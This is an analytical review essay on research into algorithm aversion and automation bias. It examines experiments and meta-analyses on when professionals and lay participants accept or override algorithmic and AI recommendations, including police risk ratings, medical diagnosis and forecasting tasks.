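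A more promising explanation is that people expect humans to improve. Participants rated the human forecasters better than the model at learning from mistakes and getting better with practice. If a person can learn from an error and a formula can't, it makes sense to forgive the person more readily. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) supports this with five paid studies of 1,167 people doing financial or healthcare tasks. Participants used an algorithm more when it was labeled as learning.

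The 2015 experiments measured a single choice soon after the errors, so they cannot show how long the effect lasts. *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021) tracked online participants daily as they received financial advice from either a human or an algorithm. Adoption began at 56% for the human and 58% for the algorithm. By the seventh day, the algorithm was ahead by about 16 points. Then the advice failed, and adoption fell to 56% for the human and 54% for the algorithm. The algorithm's adoption fell further, as the 2015 results would predict, but only to about the same level as the human's. Three days later, adoption was 65% for the algorithm and 58% for the human, a difference small enough to be due to chance. People who use the same tool every week may return to it after seeing it fail.

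### Letting people adjust the forecast

The participants in 2015 had to accept all of the model's forecasts or none of them. Few workplaces work like this, since a professional can usually overrule one recommendation and accept the next. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether some freedom to change the output would make people more willing to use an imperfect model. (The journal published the final version in 2018.)

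Participants forecast how high school students had scored on a mathematics test. The researchers told them that a model's estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. In a laboratory experiment with 288 people, only 32% chose to use the model when they could not change its forecasts. That share was 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could completely overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

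A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied how far they could adjust the model's forecasts. The share choosing the model was 47% when they could not adjust them, 68% when they could adjust them by up to 2 percentiles, and 71% when the limit was either 5 or 10. People therefore wanted some control but hardly cared how much. Those allowed 10 percentiles moved forecasts by only 5 on average, and those allowed 2 moved them by only 1.3.

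Having some control made people more accurate because it led them to start from the model's forecasts instead of their own. *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, a German working paper, replicated the main result that letting people change the output by a few per cent was enough to reduce aversion.

The third experiment is the most relevant to error visibility, because the 818 participants got feedback before choosing. They made ten forecasts using the model, with either no adjustments, adjustments of up to 10 percentiles, or unlimited adjustments. They then learned their average error and how much money they had earned, and chose a method for ten more forecasts.

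More than 80% of each group chose to keep using the model, most often with adjustments, while 11% to 19% went back to their own judgment alone. Being free to adjust the model in the first round made people more willing to use it unchanged later. Of those who had that freedom, 30% now chose to use the model without any changes, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to use it that way.

People tolerated the algorithm's errors more in these experiments than in the 2015 ones, which may be partly because the feedback was different. In 2015, people saw each forecast beside the true result. Here they saw an average error for the round, so they had no single embarrassing miss to remember. The two sets of experiments also offered different choices, so we cannot tell how much of the greater tolerance came from the feedback and how much from the freedom to adjust.

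People also want control over forecasts made by another person. In a further experiment with about 2,000 people, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants a person's forecasts instead of an algorithm's. Allowing participants to adjust the forecasts by 5 percentiles raised the share accepting the person's from 21% to 41%, and the share accepting the algorithm's from 46% to 69%. Participants were reluctant to commit to forecasts from either source, and more reluctant when the source was a person.

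A right to override could have a similar effect at work. Spanish police officers may overrule VioGén, which might make the system acceptable to officers who would object to a binding score. They might then use the right sparingly, as the participants did. The comparison is limited because the participants changed the model's forecasts by small amounts, while an officer changes a risk category. An employer who counted every small adjustment as an override would have recorded many overrides in these experiments, even though the participants had chosen to rely on the model.

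### Algorithms nobody has seen fail

Logg and colleagues studied people who had no information about an algorithm's past performance. Participants preferred algorithmic advice both when guessing a stranger's weight and in matters of taste. When 215 people forecast the chart positions of pop songs, they gave advice an average weight of 0.37 if they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.21 if they thought it came from other people. When 286 people predicted how attractive, funny and enjoyable someone would find a potential date, the weights were 0.38 and 0.26.

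People in these experiments saw only one source, and might have felt differently if they could have compared the two. Logg and colleagues therefore let some students choose between an algorithm and another participant as their adviser, and 75% chose the algorithm. Their rerun of the airline task showed that this preference weakens when the alternative is the person's own judgment.

Their comparison of national security professionals, mostly government employees and contractors, with online participants is the most relevant to workplaces. Both groups guessed the stranger's weight and estimated the chances of three events: Tesla delivering more than 80,000 electric vehicles in 2016, a Western government imposing sanctions over a cyberattack by the end of that year, and Britain formally starting its exit from the European Union by July 2017. They then saw advice, labelled as coming from either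 an algorithm or people, and could revise their answers.

The online participants gave more weight to the algorithm, while the professionals discounted both sources. The professionals had never seen this algorithm make a mistake, so visible errors cannot explain why they discounted it. The experiment therefore counts against the idea that professionals follow algorithms as long as the errors stay hidden.

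Logg and colleagues conclude that ignoring the algorithm made the professionals less accurate. The professionals and the online participants were about equally accurate with human advice, but the online participants did better with algorithmic advice. This evidence is weak because it rests on three events. The advice was good on Tesla, roughly neutral on Britain and badly wrong on the sanctions, which it gave a 12% chance shortly before they happened. On the paper's scoring rule, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible, the advice scored 0.68 on average, worse than the 0.50 earned by answering 50% to every question. These questions were therefore a poor test of whether professionals are wrong to ignore advice in general, though they may well be.

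The experiment is better evidence of how professionals behave when they are free to ignore advice. The participants were entering a raffle for an iPad, no supervisor would see their answers, and no rule required them to take the advice seriously.

### Differences in method

Some of the conflict between aversion and appreciation comes from what researchers ask people to do. Logg and Schlund (2024) distinguish hypothetical from real judgments. A person may say they would reject a computer's medical advice, yet move towards an algorithm's estimate when they have a real question to answer. This could explain much of the aversion in surveys, but it does not explain the 2015 experiments, whose participants gave up real money by betting on the weaker forecaster.

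People's actual preferences can also be a poor guide to the advice they actually use. *Effects of Hybridization on Trust in Forecasting Advice* (Himmelstein, 2022) summarises three earlier studies in which people received forecasting advice from human experts, an algorithm or a combination of the two. When asked, people preferred the combination. When they were simply given advice, its source made no difference to how far they changed their forecasts. They revised only about half the time, although the advice would have improved their accuracy on average. Preference also failed to predict use in the later experiments by Himmelstein and Budescu.

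*Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) found something similar when people judged finished work. Participants evaluated answers to economic questions and were given varying information about whether a person or an algorithm had written them. They did not systematically favour the human answers.

The effect of seeing errors depends even more on the method. In the forecasting research that Harvey and De Baets set out to explain, feedback made people less likely to choose algorithms but more inclined to take their advice. When professionals respond to a recommendation on a screen, their task is more like taking advice than choosing an algorithm. Seeing errors at work might therefore make them less keen to buy or keep a system but no less likely, and perhaps more likely, to accept its individual recommendations.

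Researchers have also tended to overstate how hard algorithm aversion is to overcome. In *Algorithm aversion is too often presented as though it were non-compensatory*, Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) ask whether greater accuracy can make up for people's dislike of an algorithm. They discuss experiments by Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge on resistance to medical AI, in which patients preferred the human when the human and the AI were equally accurate but embraced the AI when it was more accurate. Pezzo and Beckstead found that none of the more than 25 articles citing this work mentioned the condition of equal accuracy, and a few cited it as proof that people reject even a superior AI.

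### What the meta-analyses count

Two large reviews published in 2025 pooled this literature. Both report their results as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual responses. A negative value means people responded less favourably to AI than to a human.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants and found that people judged AI slightly less favourably than humans on average (d = −0.21). If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person judging an AI would be less favourable than a randomly chosen person judging a human about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

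Responses varied a good deal around the average. They were most negative to robots and other physical forms of AI, and more negative in transport and public safety than in business and management. Aversion has shrunk over the years, and for judgments of competence and performance it was close to zero in the most recent studies. It was also smaller in studies closer to real life, as one would expect if hypothetical questions exaggerate it.

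The other review, *AI aversion or appreciation?* by Qin and colleagues, covers 442 effect sizes from more than 160 studies and tries to predict which response will occur. It proposes that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and see no need for a decision tailored to the individual. Otherwise, it predicts that they will prefer the human. The supplement tests this by sorting the decisions into four groups. The results below exclude eight outliers.

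| | Little need for personalization | High need for personalization |
|---|---|---|
| AI seen as more capable | +0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI seen as less capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

The pattern fits the theory, since only one group shows appreciation. Even in that group, 80% of new studies should fall between −0.14 and +0.67, so some would still find aversion. The theory also does not easily explain why police officers accept almost every rating from systems like VioGén. Protecting a particular woman from a particular man seems to call for a highly individual judgment, and public safety is among the areas where Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses.

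Both reviews, which were not designed to explain officers' behaviour, count any less favourable response to AI as aversion, whether or not the AI was better than the human. A customer who prefers a human waiter to a robot would count, as would a job applicant who thinks an automated interview is unfair. These attitudes matter to businesses and the public, but they are very different from giving up a superior forecasting tool after seeing it err.

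Few of the people studied were professionals making decisions in their own field. Zehnle and colleagues reviewed the responses of consumers. The 83 articles in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* deal mainly with people who receive a decision or service, such as patients, job applicants, restaurant customers and news readers. Exceptions include the experiment with national security professionals and a study of whether teachers take advice from computerised models. A newer and larger review, *A meta-analysis of the effects of AI agent implementation on customer-level outcomes* (Srinivasa Raja, Orazi and colleagues, 2026), covers 82,751 participants but is also about customers.

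### How much hidden errors could explain at work

The experiments are good evidence that seeing an algorithm's mistakes, one at a time and beside the right answers, can make people less willing to choose it. Hidden errors are thus a plausible reason some professionals remain content with their tools. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms whose errors they never see.

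However, not seeing an algorithm's errors is unlikely to be enough to explain acceptance rates of around 95%. In the rerun of the airline task, where nobody had seen the model fail, about a third of people still preferred their own judgment. The national security professionals had not seen their algorithm fail either, and they largely ignored it. Acceptance rates also include cases where the officer and the system would have agreed anyway, but if officers disagree with a system even fairly often, they must have some reason to follow it besides not knowing about its mistakes.

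Professionals also learn about errors differently. Participants in the 2015 experiments saw all 10 or 15 outcomes within minutes. A police officer may wait months for an outcome, and some errors never come to light. In de Véricourt and Gurkan's model, this kind of selective checking can mislead a doctor. When an officer does hear of a failure, it may be from a news report of a single death that doesn't mention how many ratings were right. None of these experiments tested the effect of one disaster among thousands of unremarkable cases.

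Participants also did not have to explain their choice to anyone. If they abandoned the model, they risked a few dollars of their own money. An officer who abandons an algorithm may face questions from a supervisor, and the public may judge an algorithm's mistakes more harshly than a person's. In 2016, Dietvorst and colleagues wrote that research with professional forecasters would be especially informative.

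One group in their laboratory experiment that year faced something like an ordinary workflow. These participants didn't have to choose between the model's forecasts and their own. They saw the model's forecast for each student, knew that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and could enter any number they liked. They stayed fairly close to the model, differing from its forecasts by 8 percentiles on average, compared with 19 for people who made their forecasts without seeing the model's. By contrast, two thirds of the group that had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all chose not to use them.

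## Experiments in which the recommendation is already on the screen

Professionals often see a recommendation before they have made their own decision. If they accept so many recommendations because the recommendation is the default, they should tend to keep whichever answer came first, the algorithm's or their own. Researchers can look for this tendency by changing who answers first. In some experiments, people commit to an answer, then see the advice and may revise. In others, they see the advice from the start.

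An invented example shows how much the order could matter. Suppose a police officer reads 100 cases and would disagree with the algorithm's rating in 30 of them. In those 30, the officer keeps whatever rating is already on the form four times out of five. If the officer fills in the form before seeing the algorithm's rating, they will switch to it in 6 of the 30 cases and agree with the algorithm in 76 of the 100. If the algorithm's rating is on the form first, the officer will overrule it in 6 cases and agree with it in 94. Someone comparing the two records might conclude that they came from two officers, one who distrusts the algorithm and one who defers to it, although the officer's opinion of it is the same in both.

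### When people answer first

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave a target identification task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point. Each cadet saw ten aircraft and had a few seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each was friendly or enemy. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then offered an identification, which the researchers had made right or wrong at random. The cadets were shown their first answer again and gave a final one. The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

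In the easier rounds, people could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong AI identification in 3.9% of these trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets failed to follow correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%.

Each of these percentages is a share of all the easy trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. Kahn and colleagues also estimate the rates for only the trials with wrong advice, adjusting for differences such as age and accuracy in practice. On those trials, cadets followed the advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. The cadets still did much better, but these rates are about twice the earlier percentages.

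The 44% figure is more misleading. The advice was correct in about half of the cadets' 516 trials, or roughly 258. The paper counts 229 failures to follow it, which would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations. This is hard to believe, since they had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly during practice. The paper probably counts cadets as following advice only if they switched to it, so a cadet who was right from the start, and whom the AI then confirmed, would count as averse to the algorithm.

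If cadets were as accurate in the easy rounds as in practice, only about 60 of the correct recommendations contradicted them, and they accepted roughly half of those. The estimate is rough because the practice rounds had no time limit. If time pressure made the cadets less accurate, they disagreed with more of the correct recommendations and accepted a smaller share of those.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may protect cadets from automation bias without making them more willing to take good advice. The protection is plausible, but education was not the only difference between the two groups. The cadets were also far better at the task and took part three years later, when AI was more familiar. The claim about good advice depends on the doubtful count.

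The cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI. They switched more often when the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when testing was still under way (4.6%).

A first answer can work much like a default, although this experiment had no default in the strict sense because everyone had to enter a final answer. The person has already found reasons for the first answer and can keep it without admitting a mistake. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in the first answer.

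### How the same people make both errors

Two medical experiments provide better counts of both kinds of error. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025), 259 Swedish doctors and medical students looked at 21 photographs of children's eardrums and decided whether each ear was normal, acutely infected or had fluid behind the eardrum. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The researchers had written the suggestions and made 18 right and 3 wrong.

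Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) used a real AI system in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*. Twenty-two endoscopists watched videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, and judged whether each showed precancerous changes or early cancer. For about half of the videos, they first gave a diagnosis without the AI and then reviewed the video with it.

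The table covers only the cases in which either the participant's first answer or the AI's suggestion was right, but not both.

| Experiment | Advice was right: people corrected their wrong answer | Advice was wrong: people gave up their right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Eardrums | 784 of 1,530 (51%) | 174 of 322 (54%) |
| Barrett's oesophagus | 86 of 240 (36%) | 20 of 70 (29%) |

The doctors and students who examined eardrums gave up right answers about as readily as wrong ones. The counts in the paper do not quite match its accuracy figures, so the 51% may be too low. The endoscopists were slightly better at telling good advice from bad, but changed their minds less often overall.

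The same person can show both automation bias and algorithm aversion without holding two conflicting attitudes. Someone who cannot tell when an AI is right, and switches to its answer half the time when it disagrees, will reject half of its good advice and accept half of its bad advice. How often the AI is right then mainly determines which error looks more common. The eardrum suggestions were right six times out of seven, so participants had far more opportunities to reject good advice than to accept bad advice.

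The same arithmetic affects the main results on Barrett's oesophagus. Roser and colleagues report that endoscopists disregarded correct AI advice in 16% of decisions, whereas wrong advice overturned a correct diagnosis in only 1.9%. The AI was right in about 85% of cases, which explains much of why aversion appears eight times as common as automation bias.

Both groups became more accurate with the AI but would have done better by always following it. Accuracy on the eardrum task rose from 64% to 75%, while the AI's suggestions were 86% accurate. The endoscopists' accuracy, calculated from the study's counts, rose from 69% to 74%, compared with 85% for the AI.

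Some participants may have changed their answers even without the advice. Neither experiment included a group who looked at the same cases twice without AI, so we do not know how many would have done so. The three eardrum photographs shown with wrong suggestions were also unusually hard. Participants had diagnosed them correctly only 41% of the time without help, so they may have given up right answers partly because they were unsure of them.

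### When the advice comes first

Roser and colleagues reversed the order for the other half of their videos, so the endoscopists first gave a diagnosis with the AI and then reviewed the video without it. Taking the AI away made them less confident but no less accurate. They apparently kept the diagnoses they had reached with its help, as one would expect if people hold on to a first answer wherever it came from. Another possible explanation is that they remembered where the AI had drawn their attention.

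In Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues' *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they estimated again, with an AI's figure on the screen from the start. The gap was meant to stop them remembering their earlier answers, so the second round resembled an ordinary workflow in which the recommendation comes first. The AI was a working system with real errors, and about half its readings were highly accurate.

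Some genetic tests need at least 25% tumour cells to be reliable, so Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of that threshold. In 38 of the 560 readings with AI (7%), an expert who had been right without the AI gave a wrong estimate when the AI was also wrong. In another 29, the AI helped an expert to correct a mistake. Even so, the experts' average error fell from about 14 percentage points without AI to 12 with it.

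The 7% is close to the rates of 6% to 11% that Rosbach and colleagues report from earlier medical studies. But it is a share of all readings, including those where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so it understates how often experts abandoned a correct estimate when the AI's advice was wrong. On the other hand, pathologists' estimates vary considerably, and some experts might have changed a correct estimate to a wrong one on a second look without any AI.

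The experts' second estimates lay roughly midway between their own first estimates and the AI's, with weights of 0.55 and 0.44 respectively. The AI's weight is higher than the third or so that people typically give to advice. But it may overstate the AI's influence, because an expert and an accurate AI looking at the same tissue will tend to agree even if the expert ignores the AI.

Half of the readings had a ten-second countdown. With it, the weight experts gave the AI rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Experts gave up 19 right answers both with and without the countdown, but with it those mistakes were larger, averaging 28 percentage points instead of 19. Busy professionals may rely more on a recommendation without accepting many more wrong ones outright.

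*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which physicians using a large language model showed automation bias in their diagnoses even when the model was wrong.

These results suggest that professionals' answers shift moderately toward a recommendation on the screen, well short of the near-total acceptance among Spanish police. Rosbach and colleagues describe their pathologists as reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessments, whether or not the suggestions were right. But the pathologists had to enter their own figure in every case, so seeing the AI's figure first did not save them that work.

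### When no answer is filled in

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands in which a recommendation was on the screen but had no effect unless the participant acted on it. Participants played members of a school board that could keep only two of three new teachers. For each teacher, they saw a short written assessment by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. The instructions described the score as 95% accurate.

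The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment, so participants had to decide whether to believe the score or the assessment. The researchers told half of them that an algorithm had produced the scores and the other half that human consultants had. The table shows how many dismissed the teacher with the lowest score.

| Participants | Number | Score from an algorithm | Score from human experts |
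|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 605 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Citizens, repeated | 904 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| Civil servants | 1,345 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had expected people to defer to the algorithm more than to human experts, but they found no general tendency to do so, and the civil servants deferred to it less. Their survey took place in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over a scandal in which tax officials wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, often with the help of an algorithm that used nationality to pick out risky claims. A third of the civil servants mentioned the case when asked about algorithms in government. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% the experts, a difference that could be due to chance.

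This is not quite a test of automation bias as Skitka and others measured it, because there is no correct answer about which of these fictional teachers should have been let go. If the score was 95% accurate, the participants who ignored it may have been wrong to do so. One could even describe them as averse to scores in general, whether a person or an algorithm produced them.

The experiments show that seeing a recommendation is not enough to make people follow it. About nine in ten citizens and an even larger share of civil servants overrode the algorithm. These figures are not directly comparable with the 95% acceptance rate for VioGén, because the researchers made the evidence conflict with the score every time. They still count against the idea that officials comply merely because they can see a recommendation.

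Overriding the score was easy because the contrary evidence was in the same table and dismissing one teacher took the same effort as dismissing another. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc offer another explanation, that their participants lacked the long experience of reliable automation that pilots and doctors have. They expect deference to grow as officials get used to systems that work well.

### Following advice that fits a stereotype

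How readily people follow a recommendation may also depend on whom it concerns. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence and tested it by changing the name of the lowest-scoring teacher. Some participants saw a typical Dutch surname and others saw "El Amrani", a common name among Dutch people of Moroccan descent.

Among 792 citizens of Dutch descent, 12.3% dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher when she had a Moroccan name, compared with 8.6% when she had a Dutch one. This supports the hypothesis only weakly, because the difference is statistically significant only if one assumes in advance that any bias would go against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher. Most of the difference came from people who thought that human experts had produced the score (12.9% against 6.2%). Among those who thought an algorithm had produced it, the rates were 11.6% and 10.6%, but the experiment was too small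 to establish that the source mattered.

The civil servants, by contrast, were less likely to dismiss the Moroccan-Dutch teacher (5.0%) than the Dutch one (8.3%). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the benefits scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. They also note that civil servants answering a survey on a government-linked panel might have wanted to look unprejudiced. Either way, the result is no evidence that these officials followed scores more readily when the scores fitted a stereotype.

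Selective adherence could still matter in workplaces, because an overall acceptance rate would hide it. Suppose officials accept 95% of high-risk ratings for one ethnic group and 85% for another. If both groups receive the same number of these ratings, the overall rate is 90%, the same as if officials accepted 90% for each group. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite experiments by Green and Chen in which members of the public estimated defendants' risk of reoffending. Participants followed an algorithm more closely when it rated a black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk.

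### The effort of saying no

In most workplaces, accepting a recommendation is less work than rejecting it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of this extra work in an experiment with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and marked each figure as correct or incorrect. A random half of the workers also had to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure as incorrect.

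Workers were randomly assigned to the typing requirement, so the two groups should have trusted the AI equally, and any difference in their behaviour must come from the requirement itself. Those who had to type made fewer corrections, letting more wrong figures stand but also rejecting fewer correct ones. These effects roughly cancelled out, with accuracy at 68% for those who had to type and 66% for the others. The gap disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for the workers' characteristics.

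This is the clearest evidence here for the default position. It also fits the version of McLaughlin and Spiess's model in which every override takes effort. But effort may not fully explain the result. Someone who has to supply the right value must go back to the table to find it, and may discover that the AI's figure was correct. This would explain why needless corrections fell too. Requiring people to replace the recommendation can therefore both discourage overrides and prompt them to check the figure.

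According to Beck and colleagues, people had only a weak tendency to overlook errors to avoid work. But the work in their experiment was copying one number from a table, which takes seconds. A police officer who has to write a justification faces a bigger task, as does a caseworker under a rule like the British Home Office's, which requires reasons only for rejecting a recommendation. Someone may also read what they write. We cannot tell from the experiment how much more often people would accept a recommendation under those conditions. Beck and colleagues ask whether loan officers would behave similarly if rejecting an AI's recommendation meant extra paperwork.

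Trust mattered separately from effort. About 1,230 of the workers had answered questions about AI at least a week earlier. Those who viewed it most favourably missed more of its errors and were less accurate overall, while the sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. These attitudes were not randomly assigned, so they may be correlated with other differences between people. Kahn and colleagues, however, found that people's beliefs about AI did not predict whether they would follow its wrong identifications.

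The AI's first three figures were all wrong for half of the workers and all right for the other half, but both groups treated the remaining seven in much the same way. Unlike the participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' 2015 experiments, these workers were not told which figures were wrong, so those who missed the early errors had nothing to react to.

Many wrong figures went uncorrected because people could not recognise them. Workers caught 82% of errors where the AI had garbled the digits, and about 77% of those where it had taken a figure from the wrong year or category. When they had to understand the accounting rules to spot the error, they caught only 31%. A bonus for the most accurate workers did not help. Many of these workers probably had no clear judgment of their own, in which case leaving a wrong figure in place was not compliance bias.

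### What experience changes

Experienced professionals should be better at spotting an algorithm's mistakes. The eardrum study included people at four career stages, and the table gives the share of diagnoses each group got right without the AI and then with it.

| Clinical experience | Number of people | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 73 | 69% → 83% | 35% → 17% |
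| 5 years or less | 78 | 64% → 81% | 40% → 24% |
| 6–10 years | 74 | 67% → 83% | 42% → 27% |
| 11 years or more | 34 | 71% → 87% | 56% → 36% |

In Hedman and colleagues' data, the most experienced doctors' accuracy fell from 56% to 36% when the suggestions were wrong, the largest drop of any group in percentage points. Hedman and colleagues nevertheless write that wrong suggestions did not mislead these doctors. The doctors remained the most accurate group because they had started so far ahead. They lost about a third of their right answers, while the students lost half, so experience seems to have offered some protection. These comparisons are imprecise because there were only three wrong suggestions and 34 doctors in the most experienced group.

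More experienced pathologists also relied on the AI less. On a 0-to-1 scale similar to weight of advice, reliance fell by about 0.06 with each step up in experience, from under 5 years to 5–10, 10–15 and over 15. This does not show whether the senior pathologists were better at choosing which suggestions to ignore.

The expert endoscopists apparently followed good advice less often than the others but followed bad advice about as often, although there were only four experts. When the AI was right and they had been wrong, the experts corrected themselves in 16 of 57 cases (28%), compared with 70 of 183 (38%) for the rest. When the AI was wrong, both groups gave up a correct diagnosis a little under 30% of the time. In interviews, endoscopists often could not explain why they had disregarded the AI, beyond saying that it "did not feel right".

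Working with an algorithm for a long time may also change people's expertise. Van Zyl cites a study of doctors who had got used to AI assistance during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, they found precancerous growths at a rate of 22%, down from 28% before. If professionals' own readings become less reliable or less confident, they may disagree with the algorithm less often, and acceptance would rise without anyone suppressing a contrary opinion.

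Allen and Choudhury, in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, explain why more experience can make people either better or worse at using an algorithm. Experience improves people's ability to judge advice, though by less with each additional year, and also makes them more averse to taking it. People with moderate experience should therefore benefit most from the algorithm, since they know enough to use it well and are not yet too sure of themselves to take its advice.

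In one experiment, corporate IT support workers resolved some technical problems by hand and others with a machine-learning tool that listed the most likely solutions. Only workers with moderate experience did significantly better with the tool. The least and most experienced workers both tended to ignore its correct suggestions, apparently for different reasons. Novices had trouble assessing and applying the suggestions, while veterans rejected them despite being the best equipped to do both.

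In interviews, the veterans said they understood the company's complex systems better than the tool did. They also felt more accountable for anything that might go wrong if they accepted its advice. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, fear of blame leads people to follow recommendations. A similar fear led these workers to turn down good advice, because they expected to answer for what they did to the system even if the tool had suggested it.

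## Experiments on requested and imposed advice

In most experiments that showed a recommendation on screen, participants could not choose whether to see it. Professionals sometimes can. A doctor might open a diagnostic tool only for a puzzling patient, whereas a Spanish police officer gets a VioGén rating in every domestic violence case. One proposed way to reconcile compliance bias with algorithm aversion is that people often follow an algorithm they distrust when they cannot avoid seeing its advice.

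Research on human advisers suggests that people tend to value advice less when they did not ask for it, and that they sometimes do the opposite of what they are advised. If professionals treated algorithms the same way, they would override imposed recommendations more often than requested ones, and few police officers would accept VioGén's risk ratings as readily as they do.

### Unrequested advice from people

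*Advise with Permission?* (Van Swol and colleagues, 2017) compared advice given with the recipient's permission, advice given without asking, and advice given after the recipient had declined it. Participants thought least of the advice they had declined and were least inclined to use it. In the first study, they responded about as well to advice given without asking as to advice they had permitted, except on a highly personal task. The second study, whose participants were not students, found a clearer preference for permitted advice.

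A rating that appears on an officer's screen is more like unsolicited advice than advice given after a refusal, so any resentment might be mild. The studies also measured participants' ratings and intentions rather than their actions, and people may act on advice they resent.

Asking for advice is also different from wanting it. *The contextual effects of advice solicitation on advice outcomes* separated the two in a survey of recent conversations and a study of hypothetical ones. People found unsolicited advice less useful and were less likely to act on it, but both solicited and unsolicited advice had better outcomes when people wanted advice. An officer who never requests a rating may still welcome one in an ambiguous case.

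Cambridge Judge Business School's *Tainted suggestions* (2021) describes research in which employees distrusted unsolicited advice from colleagues, even from friends. They trusted solicited advice far more and believed the people who gave it wanted to help. These findings may not apply to software, because employees are unlikely to think it is showing off, although they might suspect the motives of the employer who installed it.

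Rebholz and Hütter (2022), in *The advice less taken*, point out that participants in advice experiments usually know in advance that they will be able to revise their answers, which may affect how much weight they give the advice. Officers also know that a rating is coming, unlike a colleague's unexpected remark, even though they requested neither.

### Advice that backfires

Reactance is the urge to restore a freedom that seems under threat. Fitzsimons and Lehmann (2004), in *Reactance to Recommendations*, tested whether advice could provoke it. They asked 130 American undergraduates to choose among four granola bars described by taste and calories, and gave each student a recommendation about one bar. When the recommendation came from a health magazine and concerned one of the better bars, 71% of students chose that bar if the magazine recommended it and 93% if the magazine strongly recommended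 against it. Advice from a stranger at a shopping mall made no significant difference.

In a second experiment, all 90 students received the magazine's advice about that bar. Half learned that they might later receive samples of the bar they chose, and the other half learned that any samples would be of a randomly picked bar. The table shows how many chose the bar the advice was about.

| | Magazine recommended it | Magazine recommended against it |
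|---|---|---|
| Students might receive the bar they chose | 65% | 95% |
| Students might receive a random bar | 75% | 44% |

Students went against the magazine's advice only when their choice had consequences. This suggests one way a heavily imposed system could provoke less resistance than friendly advice. Officers who see the rating as the institution's decision may not feel that it takes a choice away from them.

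Responses to advice also depended on personality. In an experiment on buying a car, 92% of students who scored high on a reactance questionnaire chose the best car after a motoring magazine advised against it, compared with 47% after the magazine recommended it. Among the other students, about half chose it in either case.

These groups were small, with about 16 students each in the first experiment. None of the students had asked for advice, so we cannot tell whether asking would have prevented the backlash. They had also formed an opinion before the advice arrived, and Fitzsimons and Lehmann do not claim that people would react the same way to advice that came first. *Pushing Reactance Theory* (Zhou, Li and Dillard, 2025) reports an online experiment with 955 participants, which strongly supported the theory's account of how people respond to advice.

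The evidence of reactance to algorithms is weaker. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), participants with high perceived expertise became less willing to accept advice from an AI that gave it every time. Acceptance fell further among those whom the AI had contradicted less, though that difference could be due to chance. Annoyance at repeated contradiction was a plausible reason for the decline, but such reactance should have produced the opposite difference.

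### Algorithmic advice on request and without it

The closest comparison of requested and automatic advice from an algorithm is in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026). Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong. In one experiment (843 people), some participants could ask for the AI's answer. A second experiment (853 people) was identical except that the answer appeared automatically. In both, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. The table shows how often people declined to answer.

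| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI on request, no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| AI on request, money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| AI automatic, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
| AI automatic, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

Getting advice they hadn't requested did not make people resist it. With no money at stake, people who received advice automatically answered 7% of questions correctly, compared with 11% for those who had to request it and 28% for those without AI. However, people who could request advice did so for an average of 5.3 of the six questions, or 4.5 when money was at stake. Both experiments therefore mostly tested people who saw the AI's answer and would have chosen to look at it anyway. People also have little reason to defend their own judgment about film trivia.

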